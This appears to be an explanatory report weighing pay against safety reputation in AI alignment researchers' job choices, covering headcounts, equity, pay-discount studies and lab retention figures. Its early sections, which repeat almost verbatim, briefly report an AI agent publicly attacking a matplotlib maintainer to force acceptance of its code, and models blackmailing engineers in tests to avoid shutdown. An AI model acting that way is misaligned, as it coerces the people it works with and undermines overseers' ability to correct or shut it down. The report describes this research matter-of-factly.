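# Whether safety reputation or pay decides where AI alignment researchers work

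## Who are alignment researchers, and who employs them?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. They are a small part of the AI industry, and the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, compete to hire them. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They offer high pay and differ in safety reputation, meaning what researchers believe about how seriously a lab takes the risks of its own models. If reputation decides where alignment researchers work, a lab that neglects safety loses the people who could fix the neglect, whereas if pay decides, a rich enough lab can neglect safety and still staff its alignment team.

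### What the work involves

Much alignment research consists of finding bad behaviour in models and then training it away. Two projects at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each illustrate one of these steps.

The first began with a real incident in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, submitted code to matplotlib, a graphing library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. Anthropic (2026) calls this kind of behavior agentic misalignment, and in summer 2026 its researchers ran controlled simulations designed to bring it out. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

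The other project tried to remove such behaviour. In earlier tests, models facing a fictional dilemma had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude on the reasons behind good conduct to stop this. The Jerusalem Post reports that the improvements have held up across later Claude releases, though Anthropic, which both did the training and assessed the results, still treats the problem as unsolved.

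Other alignment researchers work on interpretability, which means trying to understand what happens inside a model. Anthropic has a method that turns a model's internal numbers into readable text, and has used it in audits before releasing new models.

Capability researchers try to make models better at tasks by designing larger training runs, better training data and more efficient methods. Their work overlaps with alignment research, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarizes a current dispute about this overlap. Critics argue that today's alignment techniques will not work on AI far more capable than people, and that they speed up the labs, which need a reasonably well-behaved model before they can release one. Defenders answer that researchers are learning things that may carry over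 to more capable AI, and that the techniques at least make the next generation or two of models safe enough to help with alignment research.

Concern about AI risk does not separate alignment researchers from capability researchers either. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* recounts how Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is capability work, so his resignation is evidence about researchers who worry about AI risk, a wider group than alignment researchers.

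The term "safety researcher" covers people who study alignment as well as those who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

### How many there are

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more on policy, governance and other non-technical work. These are rough estimates from a count that covered 70 technical organisations. Each organisation's figure is a guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and mostly leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time. Later revisions also raised the figures for past years, partly because of added organisations and partly because of changes in method, so the true number of technical staff in 2025 is probably above 600 and could be about 900.

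OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of them and xAI for two or three, which leaves around 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

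The counts of 600 and 373 cover different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much of the field works outside the big labs. Olson did not define "safety", and as Mentat points out, the word can cover alignment research, attacks on a model to expose its weak points, content moderation and policy. So 373 is more likely too high than too low for alignment researchers at those four companies. There seem to be some hundreds of alignment researchers worldwide, though this is a rough estimate.

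Many people are competing to enter the field. Short research fellowships, the usual way in, will turn out an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which surveys the projects on offer at four such programmes, mentions months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term safety jobs. Employers lack senior people who can pick a research direction, work without supervision and train others. Labs bid against each other mostly for these few, so a finding about them may not hold for a new graduate with only one offer.

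### Who employs them

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* has a useful map in its appendix.

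## Who are alignment researchers, and who employs them?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. They are a small group within the much larger AI industry, and the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, compete to hire them. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They offer high pay but differ in safety reputation, meaning what researchers believe about how seriously a lab takes the risks of its own models. If pay decides where alignment researchers work, a rich enough lab can neglect safety and still staff its alignment team, but if reputation decides, that neglect drives away the people who could fix it.

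### What the work involves

Much of alignment research is finding bad behaviour in models and then training it away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, has a project on each of these tasks.

The first is based on a real incident. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. Anthropic (2026) calls this kind of conduct agentic misalignment, and in summer 2026 its researchers ran controlled simulations to elicit it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

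The other project tried to remove such behaviour. In earlier tests, models facing a fictional dilemma had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude on the reasons behind good conduct to stop this. According to The Jerusalem Post, the improvements have held up across later Claude releases, though Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. Anthropic did both the training and the assessment of it.

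Other alignment researchers work on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. One Anthropic method turns a model's internal numbers into readable text, and the company has used it in audits before releasing new models.

Capability researchers, by contrast, try to make models better at tasks, for instance through larger training runs or better training data. The two jobs overlap, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) summarizes a current dispute about this overlap. Critics argue that today's alignment techniques will not work on AI far more capable than people, and that they speed up the labs, which need a reasonably well-behaved model before they can release one. Defenders answer that researchers are learning things that may carry over, and that the techniques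 at least make the next generation or two of models safe enough to help with alignment research.

Motive does not separate the groups either. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* recounts how Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, is capability work, so Coxon's resignation is evidence about researchers who worry about AI risk, not all of whom are alignment researchers.

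"Safety researcher" is a wider term than "alignment researcher". It includes people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, as well as those who study alignment.

### How many there are

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more on policy, governance and other non-technical work. These are rough estimates, made for each organisation from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and the technical figure covers 70 organisations. The count mostly leaves out staff who spend only part of their time on safety. The latest revision also raised the figures for past years, partly because the counter added organisations and partly because the method changed. The true number of technical staff in 2025 is probably above 600 and could be around 900.

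*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a newspaper column by Olson (2026), counts roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI employs about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves around 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

The counts of 600 and 373 cover different things, so they don't show that a bit over a third of the field works outside the big labs. Olson did not define "safety", which, as Mentat points out, can cover alignment research, attacks on a model to expose its weak points, content moderation and policy. So 373 is more likely too high than too low as a count of alignment researchers at those four companies. The number of alignment researchers worldwide seems to be in the hundreds, but this is only a rough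 estimate.

Getting into the field is still competitive. Research fellowships, the usual way in, will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg surveys the projects offered by four such programmes and mentions months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term safety jobs. Employers lack senior people who can work without supervision and train others. Labs probably compete mostly for these few, so findings about them may not apply to a new graduate who accepts their only offer.

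### Who employs them

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of published research, has an appendix listing the organisations whose papers it treats as AI safety work. It lists Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies that train large models themselves. These companies give alignment researchers direct access to the newest models and can pay them partly in shares.

Many of the others on the list are non-profit research groups, such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some non-profits are evaluators, which test other organisations' models. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). A non-profit has no shares to give, so a researcher who moves there from a lab can't get rich from the new employer's growth. The same is true of government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and university centres, such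 as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

### What a lab pays, and who checks its models

Compensation at a lab consists mainly of a fixed salary, a cash bonus paid at signing or once a year, and equity. Equity is shares in the employer, or options to buy them at a set price, and its value moves with the company's. It vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in instalments, commonly over about four years. Someone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part.

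Because shares vest over several years, someone can join a lab for its reputation and stay for the money, even if nobody raises their pay. Suppose a researcher joins on a salary of $400,000, a bonus of $100,000 and $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, which comes to $1 million a year. If the share price then triples, each year's shares are worth $1.5 million instead of $500,000, and after one year the researcher still has $4.5 million to vest. A rival offer that would have won at the start may now be far too small.

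Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so employees can't turn part of this wealth into cash until the company allows a sale or lists on a stock exchange. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let some Anthropic staff sell equity they have earned. The registration document for that listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), also describes a special class of shares for employees. These are easy to mistake for pay, but they carry only votes on a few matters and no economic rights. They may still offer influence, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that otherwise elects most of the board. An alignment researcher might value that influence, which is neither compensation nor quite the same as reputation.

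External testing means that people who do not work for a lab examine its models or safeguards. For example, a lab can host embedded evaluators, outsiders who test from inside the company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that Anthropic will host such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but that its other proposals for pacing AI development would have to bind the whole industry. External testing may improve a lab's reputation with researchers, and it also creates safety jobs outside the labs.

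### What it means for a factor to decide

A factor decides a choice if changing that factor alone would have changed the choice. Suppose a researcher has two offers. Lab A pays $1 million a year and has, in this researcher's eyes, a poor safety record. Lab B pays $600,000 and has a good one. The researcher picks B and so gives up $400,000 a year, which economists call a compensating differential. Suppose also that this researcher would give up at most $700,000 a year for the better reputation. Reputation decided the choice, because the researcher would have picked A if the labs' reputations were equal. But pay can decide too. If A offered $200,000 more, the gap would be $600,000 and the researcher would still pick B. If A offered $400,000 more, the gap would be $800,000 and the researcher would pick A. Whether pay decides therefore depends on the size of the change in pay.

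*W* differs from person to person. Some people would refuse to work at a lab they distrust no matter how much it paid, and others hardly care whether they trust it. Neither group responds to a slightly better offer, so a lab that wants to hire more alignment researchers has to win the marginal recruits, whose choice would change if an offer were a little different.

*W* can also be negative. Halberstadt argues that worried researchers should take alignment jobs at frontier labs, because equally skilled but less worried people would otherwise fill them, and because insiders have more influence. For someone who accepts this argument, a lab's poor safety record may be a reason to join.

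We can't observe what a researcher would have done with a different offer, so the most plentiful evidence is the reasons people give. Fortune (2024) reported that attention to safety was helping AI companies attract talent. But researchers who moved for the money have little reason to say so, while those who took a pay cut have every reason to mention the mission. Companies benefit in both cases, since a lab known for safety recruits more easily if people believe its reputation is why others joined. Even a sincere answer may be wrong, because a researcher who says "I came for the mission" might have chosen differently for another $2 million.

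A researcher's choice of employer is better evidence when pay and safety reputation favour different employers, as with labs A and B. Such cases are hard to find, partly because the two factors often favour the same employer. Anthropic presents itself as committed to safety and its shares have risen a great deal, so a researcher's decision to stay there fits either explanation. Researchers also rarely publish the offers they turned down, and the value of any equity in them was uncertain at the time. Employers differ in computing power, colleagues, location and freedom to publish as well, and any of these could account for the choice.

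The third kind of evidence is what people do after an employer's safety reputation or pay changes. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI had left. The timing suggests that reputation mattered, but other things had changed too. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never given the team the resources it promised, so the job was worse than the one people had accepted, and the company was going through several unrelated scandals in the same weeks.

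A wave of departures means little without knowing how many people would have left anyway. The usual baseline is a company's overall retention rate, which includes many employees who aren't alignment researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% of job postings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both. Postings don't measure current staff, but they show where the companies are growing. Figures for technical staff alone are only somewhat better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, and alignment researchers would be a very small share of the engineers in that category.

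## Do workers in general accept lower pay for work they believe in?

Some workers accept lower pay for work they believe in, but usually not much lower. Economists studying biologists, data-entry workers, Swiss students and much of the Swedish workforce have mostly found discounts of around 10% to 20% of pay. None of these studies covered AI researchers or people choosing between offers worth millions, so the percentages may not apply to alignment researchers, though much of the reasoning does.

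### Weighing pay against everything else

A person takes the lower-paid of two jobs when its benefits besides pay matter more to them than the money they give up. These benefits can include trust in the employer, interesting work and good colleagues.

Extra pay does less good to someone who is already rich. A common model treats utility as the natural logarithm of a person's total money (wealth plus pay), so every doubling adds the same amount of utility. Suppose a researcher can earn $1 million a year at a lab they trust or $3 million at one they don't. Ignoring tax and spending, a researcher with $1 million in savings would end the year with either $2 million or $4 million, a difference in utility of ln(4) − ln(2), or about 0.69. One with $40 million in savings would end it with $41 million or $43 million, a difference of about 0.05. The extra $2 million therefore adds about a fifteenth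 as much utility for the richer researcher.

Suppose both researchers value working at the trusted lab at 0.2. The one with $1 million in savings takes the higher offer, because 0.69 is more than 0.2. The one with $40 million stays at the trusted lab, and would stay even without pay, since adding $3 million to $40 million is worth only 0.07. Someone with about $8 million in savings would value the two offers equally.

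If the trusted lab offers $1 million, the distrusted lab would need to pay a little over $10 million a year to hire the richer researcher, compared with about $1.4 million for the researcher with modest savings. Growth in the value of Anthropic's shares may have moved some of its employees from modest savings to the richer researcher's position.

The assumption of logarithmic utility suits people who spend their money on themselves. Someone who plans to give the money away may value the fortieth million almost as much as the first, because a charity can use it just as well. Being wealthy would then do little to make a high offer less attractive. Such donors are probably not rare among people who worry about AI risk and want to fund work on it.

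### The marginal recruit

How much an employer saves on pay by being trusted depends on how much the last person it needs to hire would give up, not on the average. Suppose a distrusted lab pays $1 million, and six of ten researchers would give up $900,000, $700,000, $500,000, $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000 of that to work at a trusted lab. The other four would give up nothing, so the average is $270,000. If the trusted lab pays everyone the same, it can hire the three who care most for $500,000 each, but it has to offer $900,000 to hire six people and $1 million to hire all ten.

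A lab can pay much less while it is small and hires mainly people who care about its mission, but the saving shrinks as the lab grows. It could try to pay each person differently, but it doesn't know how much pay each would give up, and researchers have good reason not to say.

By the same argument, employers with a bad reputation have to pay more. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, trace this idea to Adam Smith, who thought opera singers earned so much because the public looked down on their profession. He expected their pay to fall if the prejudice faded, because more people would want to sing. In the economists' model, the people who mind disreputable jobs least take them, and the wage is just high enough to attract the last person the employer needs.

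### What people give up for work they value

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) is the study closest to the case of alignment researchers. It tests whether scientists accept lower salaries in return for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research, which some companies allow and others don't. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship, a temporary research post after the PhD, and compared the offers each person had received. Comparing the salaries of different people wouldn't answer the question, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. The main sample has 164 offers to 66 people.

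Stern found that, across different people, jobs with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, though the difference was too small to be reliable. Among offers to the same person, those with more freedom paid less. Williams (2015) puts the discount at about 20% in the lecture notes *Scientific workforce*. Stern found a similar pattern when looking only at jobs outside universities.

In Stern's model, firms that encourage publishing can also pay more than firms that don't. Take a scientist of ability *g*, and let *a* be how strongly scientists value publishing, *b* how much publishing adds to the firm's profit from their work, and *s* the share of that extra profit they can win in bargaining. A firm that encourages publishing then pays the scientist *g* × (*s* × *b* − *a*) more than a firm that doesn't, so its pay is lower only if *a* is larger than *s* × *b*. Something similar could happen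 at a lab whose safety reputation brings in customers. Alignment researchers who help to earn that reputation can ask for a share of the proceeds, and might earn as much as they would elsewhere even if they care a lot about safety.

Publishing also helps a scientist find the next job, so part of the 20% may be an investment in a career. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and found that the extra pay they wanted in return for giving up publishing varied widely, with some wanting none. Those who saw publishing mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less than those who saw it as a way to advance knowledge. An alignment researcher's reasons for accepting lower pay can be unclear in the same way, since a job at a respected lab looks good on a CV whatever the researcher thinks of the lab's mission.

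Experiments avoid some of this by randomly choosing which workers learn that an employer does good. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments on websites for short-term jobs. In the one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 434 workers named the lowest pay they would accept for a one-minute task of interpreting an image. Workers who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. The gap of about 11% is only weakly significant. Most of the effect came from workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message reduced that difference by about 6 cents.

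On the other website, Elance, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who had read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131. A few very high bids account for much of this 44% reduction. When Burbano left out extreme bids, the reduction fell to around $30, which is still large. The message they read also promised excellent service to customers, and Burbano could not separate the effect of that promise from the rest.

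The workers may have accepted lower pay for quite selfish reasons. On Mechanical Turk, people who took the charity message as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less pay. Once Burbano allowed for this, feeling good about the employer made no clear difference. A safety reputation could work in the same way, because a researcher may expect a lab that keeps its public promises to keep its private ones too, such as promises of computing power.

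Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared how a charitable purpose and higher pay affect whether people apply for a job. They set up a data company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people replied, and each then received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Roughly half of the emails included four extra sentences explaining that the company served charities at cost. The table gives the share of people in each group who applied.

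| Hourly wage | Without the charity message | With the charity message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

On average, the message raised applications by about three-quarters as much as the extra $4 did, so it was worth roughly $3 an hour to the marginal applicant. The job at $11 with the message drew slightly fewer applicants than the job at $15 without it. The message also attracted better workers, who needed about 15% less time per task. Together, the message and the higher wage improved speed and accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the same holds for AI labs, a safety reputation and high pay would strengthen each other, which would help labs that can afford both.

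A good cause can also worsen workers' conduct after they are hired. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked when the firm engaged in social responsibility. They suspect moral licensing, in which people who feel they are doing good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. The study concerns conduct, not pay, but it suggests that workers who accept lower pay for a cause don't always save their employer money.

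Jobs that last minutes or days can't show whether workers accept lower pay throughout a career. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) looked for evidence of this in Swedish records that match workers to employers, in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, a working paper revised in July 2026. They asked survey participants to rate how environmentally sustainable different kinds of business were (ProMarket, 2021). The ratings cover 95 sectors, which account for 98% of the employment in the data. In the 2022 version, workers in the more sustainable sectors earned about 9% less. Clark (2023), in the newspaper column *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms*, gives a range of 9% to 15% for similar people doing the same job. Clark also reports that the gap is larger for highly skilled workers and has widened since 2001.

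Greener jobs might pay less because they are easier, or because they lead to better jobs later. Krueger and colleagues tested both explanations and think them unlikely, and the NZ Herald reports that staff in the greener sectors work longer hours. It is harder to rule out that oil and mining companies pay more because they have more money to share with their staff. The economists also followed people who changed jobs, which deals with differences between workers, but people who leave a rich industry for a poorer one tend to lose pay whatever their views on the environment.

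The NZ Herald also describes a finding that companies typically raised wages by about 6.5% in the year after an environmental, social or governance scandal. A lab that loses its reputation for safety might have to do the same, but 6.5% is a small cost to a company whose share price can triple.

### Avoiding work that seems wrong

People may care more about avoiding bad work than about getting into good work, and the best evidence for this comes from experiments by Schneider and colleagues. The researchers began with Swiss wage data for 2010 to 2016 and asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, such as weapons, tobacco and consumer credit. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on the list of industries and on who rated them. The comparison adjusts for age, experience and several other factors, but not for every difference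 between industries.

To isolate the moral element, they created small labour markets in a laboratory. In one experiment, 240 participants in groups of six named the wages they wanted for advising a client. In some groups the job was to give honest advice, and in others it was to tell a lie that would probably cost the client money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. Over 15 rounds, the wage for honest advice settled near 2.90 Swiss francs. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the difference grew over time.

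Participants had earlier played a separate game that showed which of them would lie for money. In the groups with the dishonest job, those who would lie asked for work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the more honest participants. About a fifth of the more honest participants never asked for work in any round, even though they could see after each round that others were earning high wages from it.

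A later experiment with 354 participants bears on the argument that worried researchers should join labs they distrust and do good from the inside. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A computer took any job that no human wanted, so refusing did not change how much of this work got done. A human worker could reduce the harm by paying 0.20 francs to move less money, which the computer never did. Someone who cared only about results should therefore have taken the harmful job as readily as a good one.

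The more honest participants asked for the harmful job 79% of the time, against 97% for the rest, and they wanted higher wages for it. The market wage for the harmful job was about 0.55 francs higher than for a matching good job, in which workers spread a true statement and moved money to the charity. Across both kinds of job, the honest participants who were hired chose the more generous option 40% of the time, against 16% for the others. Those who stayed away therefore left the harmful work to people who were less inclined to soften it. If alignment researchers behave like this, a lab with a poor safety record will struggle to hire the people who would do most to improve it, even when those people could accept the case for joining.

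Participants did not accept lower pay for the good job than for a neutral job that involved moving toy bricks to no purpose. The difference was 0.03 francs, well within chance. The honest participants were no keener on the good job than the others.

This null result is hard to reconcile with the pay discounts that Burbano, and Hedblom and colleagues, found for employers with good causes. One possible reason is that workers in the laboratory knew exactly how they would be paid and treated, so they didn't need to treat a good cause as a sign of a good employer. The sums were also tiny. If the result holds for larger sums, a lab with a bad safety reputation would have to pay more than an ordinary employer, but a lab with a good one may not be able to pay less.

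### What carries over to researchers offered millions

Under the logarithmic rule, a person with no savings who puts a value of 0.2 on a job will give up about 18% of their pay for it, whether the pay is $50,000 or $5 million. Stern found a similar discount among biologists. If alignment researchers valued a lab's safety reputation about as much as biologists valued publishing, most researchers with modest savings would leave a trusted lab for triple the pay, and most of those with tens of millions would stay. This is a rough guess, because the two values may differ.

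Alignment researchers may well care more than that. Many of them think that badly built AI could kill a great many people, which is a stronger reason to choose one employer over another than the freedom to publish a biology paper. Some take jobs at non-profits for a fraction of what a lab would pay. Someone with $1 million in savings who turns down $1 million a year for a job that pays $200,000 must put a value of at least 0.5 on it. For others the value may be close to zero, and *The Price of Silence* found a wide spread, which suggests that an average would describe neither group well.

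The largest pay difference randomised in these studies was between $11 and $15 an hour, or 36%. None offered people anything like triple pay to work for an employer they distrusted, so it's unclear whether preferences that outweigh a 36% raise would outweigh a 200% one. The studies also measure wages, whereas much of a lab researcher's compensation is equity. People can disagree about what the same shares will be worth, so a researcher who seems to have given up money for a lab's reputation may simply have expected its shares to rise.

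The most capable workers often responded more than others. Burbano's top-rated workers gave up the most pay, the Swedish gap is larger for highly skilled people, and in *The Price of Silence* the more able scientists wanted more money to stop publishing. Labs compete hardest for senior alignment researchers, so safety reputation may matter more in hiring them than the average discounts suggest. But able people also tend to have more savings, which under the logarithmic rule would by itself make them more willing to give up pay.

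The biggest difference between the people in these studies and alignment researchers is how much they know about the employer. The workers on Mechanical Turk and the applicants in the 12 cities had never heard of the company, so a few sentences were enough to change their behaviour. Alignment researchers often have friends at several labs and have read years of argument about those labs. Another statement about a lab's values would probably influence them very little, but a change in what the lab does could influence them much more.

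## What do the retention and migration figures show?

Staff have left Anthropic less often than they have left OpenAI. In 2023, Google DeepMind gained about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost. It now gains about two. Most of the published evidence comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and Zeki Data, a British data company, which both follow people's careers through public information. Neither separates alignment researchers from other staff.

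### SignalFire's retention rates

In its May report on tech hiring, SignalFire (2025) compared the share of new hires still at each company after two years. Anthropic kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. These rates cover all staff, not just researchers. Meta's rate covers the whole company, because its AI group had no LinkedIn page of its own.

The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek, which did not exist for the whole period it examined, 2023 to 2024. Jackson (2025) reports in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that the Anthropic employees counted had joined between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes them as hired over the last two years. That can't be right, since someone who joined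 eight months ago could not have stayed for two years. The 80% retention figure therefore describes people who chose Anthropic when it was small and fairly obscure.

If the same share of people leaves every year, Anthropic's 80% retention after two years means that about 10.6% leave each year, because 0.894 × 0.894 is 0.80. The equivalent rates are 11.7% for DeepMind, 18.1% for OpenAI and 20% for Meta. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at major tech companies stay for four years, which means about 15% leave each year. Anthropic and DeepMind lost a smaller share than that, and OpenAI lost a slightly larger one.

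Part of any gap between labs may come from their mix of jobs. SignalFire (2026) reported yearly attrition of about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff at 12 large tech companies. At those rates, a company with only engineers would keep 83% of its staff over two years and one with only salespeople would keep 76%, even if both were equally good employers. SignalFire published one rate per lab in 2025 and did not adjust for job mix.

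Retention rates also count dismissals the same way as resignations. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, and anyone laid off within two years of joining lowers its rate, even if they wanted to stay. Meta's 64% is therefore a poor guide to whether AI researchers wanted to work there.

The 2026 report combines OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere into a single group and gives no newer rates for individual labs. The 80% that people still quote therefore describes hires from 2023 or earlier.

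### How much could be chance

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean anything. SignalFire did not publish the size of its groups, but The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so about 100 people is a reasonable guess for the Anthropic group.

The standard error of the gap between two retention rates, *p* and *q*, in groups of size *n* is the square root of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *n*. If each lab's group had 100 people, the standard error for rates of 80% and 78% would be 5.8 percentage points, nearly three times the gap. Even if people at both labs were equally likely to stay, a gap of at least two points would appear about 70% of the time. To tell 80% from 78% reliably, SignalFire would have needed more than 3,000 people in each group, but Anthropic had fewer than 3,000 people to count.

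The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable. If each group had 100 people, the standard error would be 6.2 points, and a gap of 13 points or more would appear by chance about 4% of the time. OpenAI's group was probably larger, which would make a gap this size even less likely to appear by chance.

This calculation assumes that each person decides alone, but people at AI labs often leave together. Nolan (2025), citing Reuters, reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing a rival start-up in February 2025. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023. If all 20 had been in a group of that size, their departures and Murati's would account for about five of the 13 points. Many people can leave a lab because one popular manager left, but in its retention rate they look like dozens of independent decisions.

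The problem is worse for a small speciality, because one departure from a lab with 20 alignment researchers lowers its retention rate by five percentage points.

### Moves between the labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. These ratios are hard to interpret because SignalFire does not state whether it adjusted for the size of each company. Without that adjustment, a large company would lose more people to a small one than it gained in return, even if staff at both were equally likely to switch.

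If the 8 to 1 ratio is a raw count, it could mean that 40 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and five moved the other way. By late 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, according to The Information. On those headcounts, 5.2% of OpenAI's staff and 1.7% of Anthropic's would have switched, so a person at OpenAI would have been about three times as likely to move. On the headcounts from the start of that year, 375 at OpenAI and 85 at Anthropic, the shares would be 10.7% and 5.9%, which is less than a twofold difference.

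Dividing by headcount alone somewhat understates the preference for Anthropic, because people can only move where there are jobs. OpenAI added about 395 people in 2023 and Anthropic about 215, so OpenAI had nearly twice as many places to fill and still drew few people from Anthropic. After allowing for both headcount and openings, the 8 to 1 ratio falls to between 3 to 1 and 6 to 1 in Anthropic's favor, which is still large.

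The DeepMind ratio may shrink further when adjusted for staff numbers. If DeepMind had 11 times as many staff as Anthropic, then 11 people moving from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one moving the other way would mean that people at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire itself says that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team was likely to see people leave.

Noncompete agreements, by contrast, may have kept some people from moving to Anthropic. Nolan's 2025 article says that DeepMind reportedly held some AI researchers to clauses that barred them from joining a rival for six to 12 months, on full pay. These clauses may also inflate DeepMind's 78% retention rate, since a person on a year's paid leave may still list DeepMind as their employer.

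### Two explanations for the same 80%

In May 2025 SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to its culture, citing autonomy for researchers, flexible working, a career path that doesn't force people into management, and engineers' liking for Claude. It did not mention safety. The report's method note describes only career data and no survey, so these reasons are SignalFire's interpretation, based partly on what some employees say.

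Two months later, SignalFire gave a different reason for the same figure. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) calls Anthropic's mission the company's strongest advantage and claims that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. SignalFire had no new data on why people stay. The article's new contributor, Nick Lewis, leads Anthropic's recruiting for sales and related jobs. He has an interest in crediting the mission and doesn't recruit researchers in that role, so this is weak evidence about them.

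SignalFire also has an interest in the answer. It invests in start-ups, which can't match the pay at big labs, so it would benefit if a clear purpose attracted talent without a huge budget, as its article advises them.

The article also reports that candidates accept 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95% for sales and related jobs. Elsewhere, SignalFire's website gives 95% as though it were the rate for the whole company. If candidates accepted because of concern about AI risk, one would expect researchers and engineers to accept more often than salespeople. They accept less often, perhaps because they have more rival offers.

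An acceptance rate also depends on who gets an offer. Lewis says that candidates for every job at Anthropic have an interview about culture and values, and that the company turns away even very strong people who don't care about its mission. Suppose 100 strong candidates care about the mission and 100 don't, and that 88% of those who care would accept an offer, compared with 50% of the rest. If Anthropic made offers to all 200, its acceptance rate would be 69%. If it made offers only to the 100 who care, the rate would be 88%, even though the company would be no more attractive to any candidate. The same screening probably raises retention. SignalFire gives no acceptance rates for other labs, so it isn't clear that 88% is unusual.

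### Zeki's figures, with growth taken out

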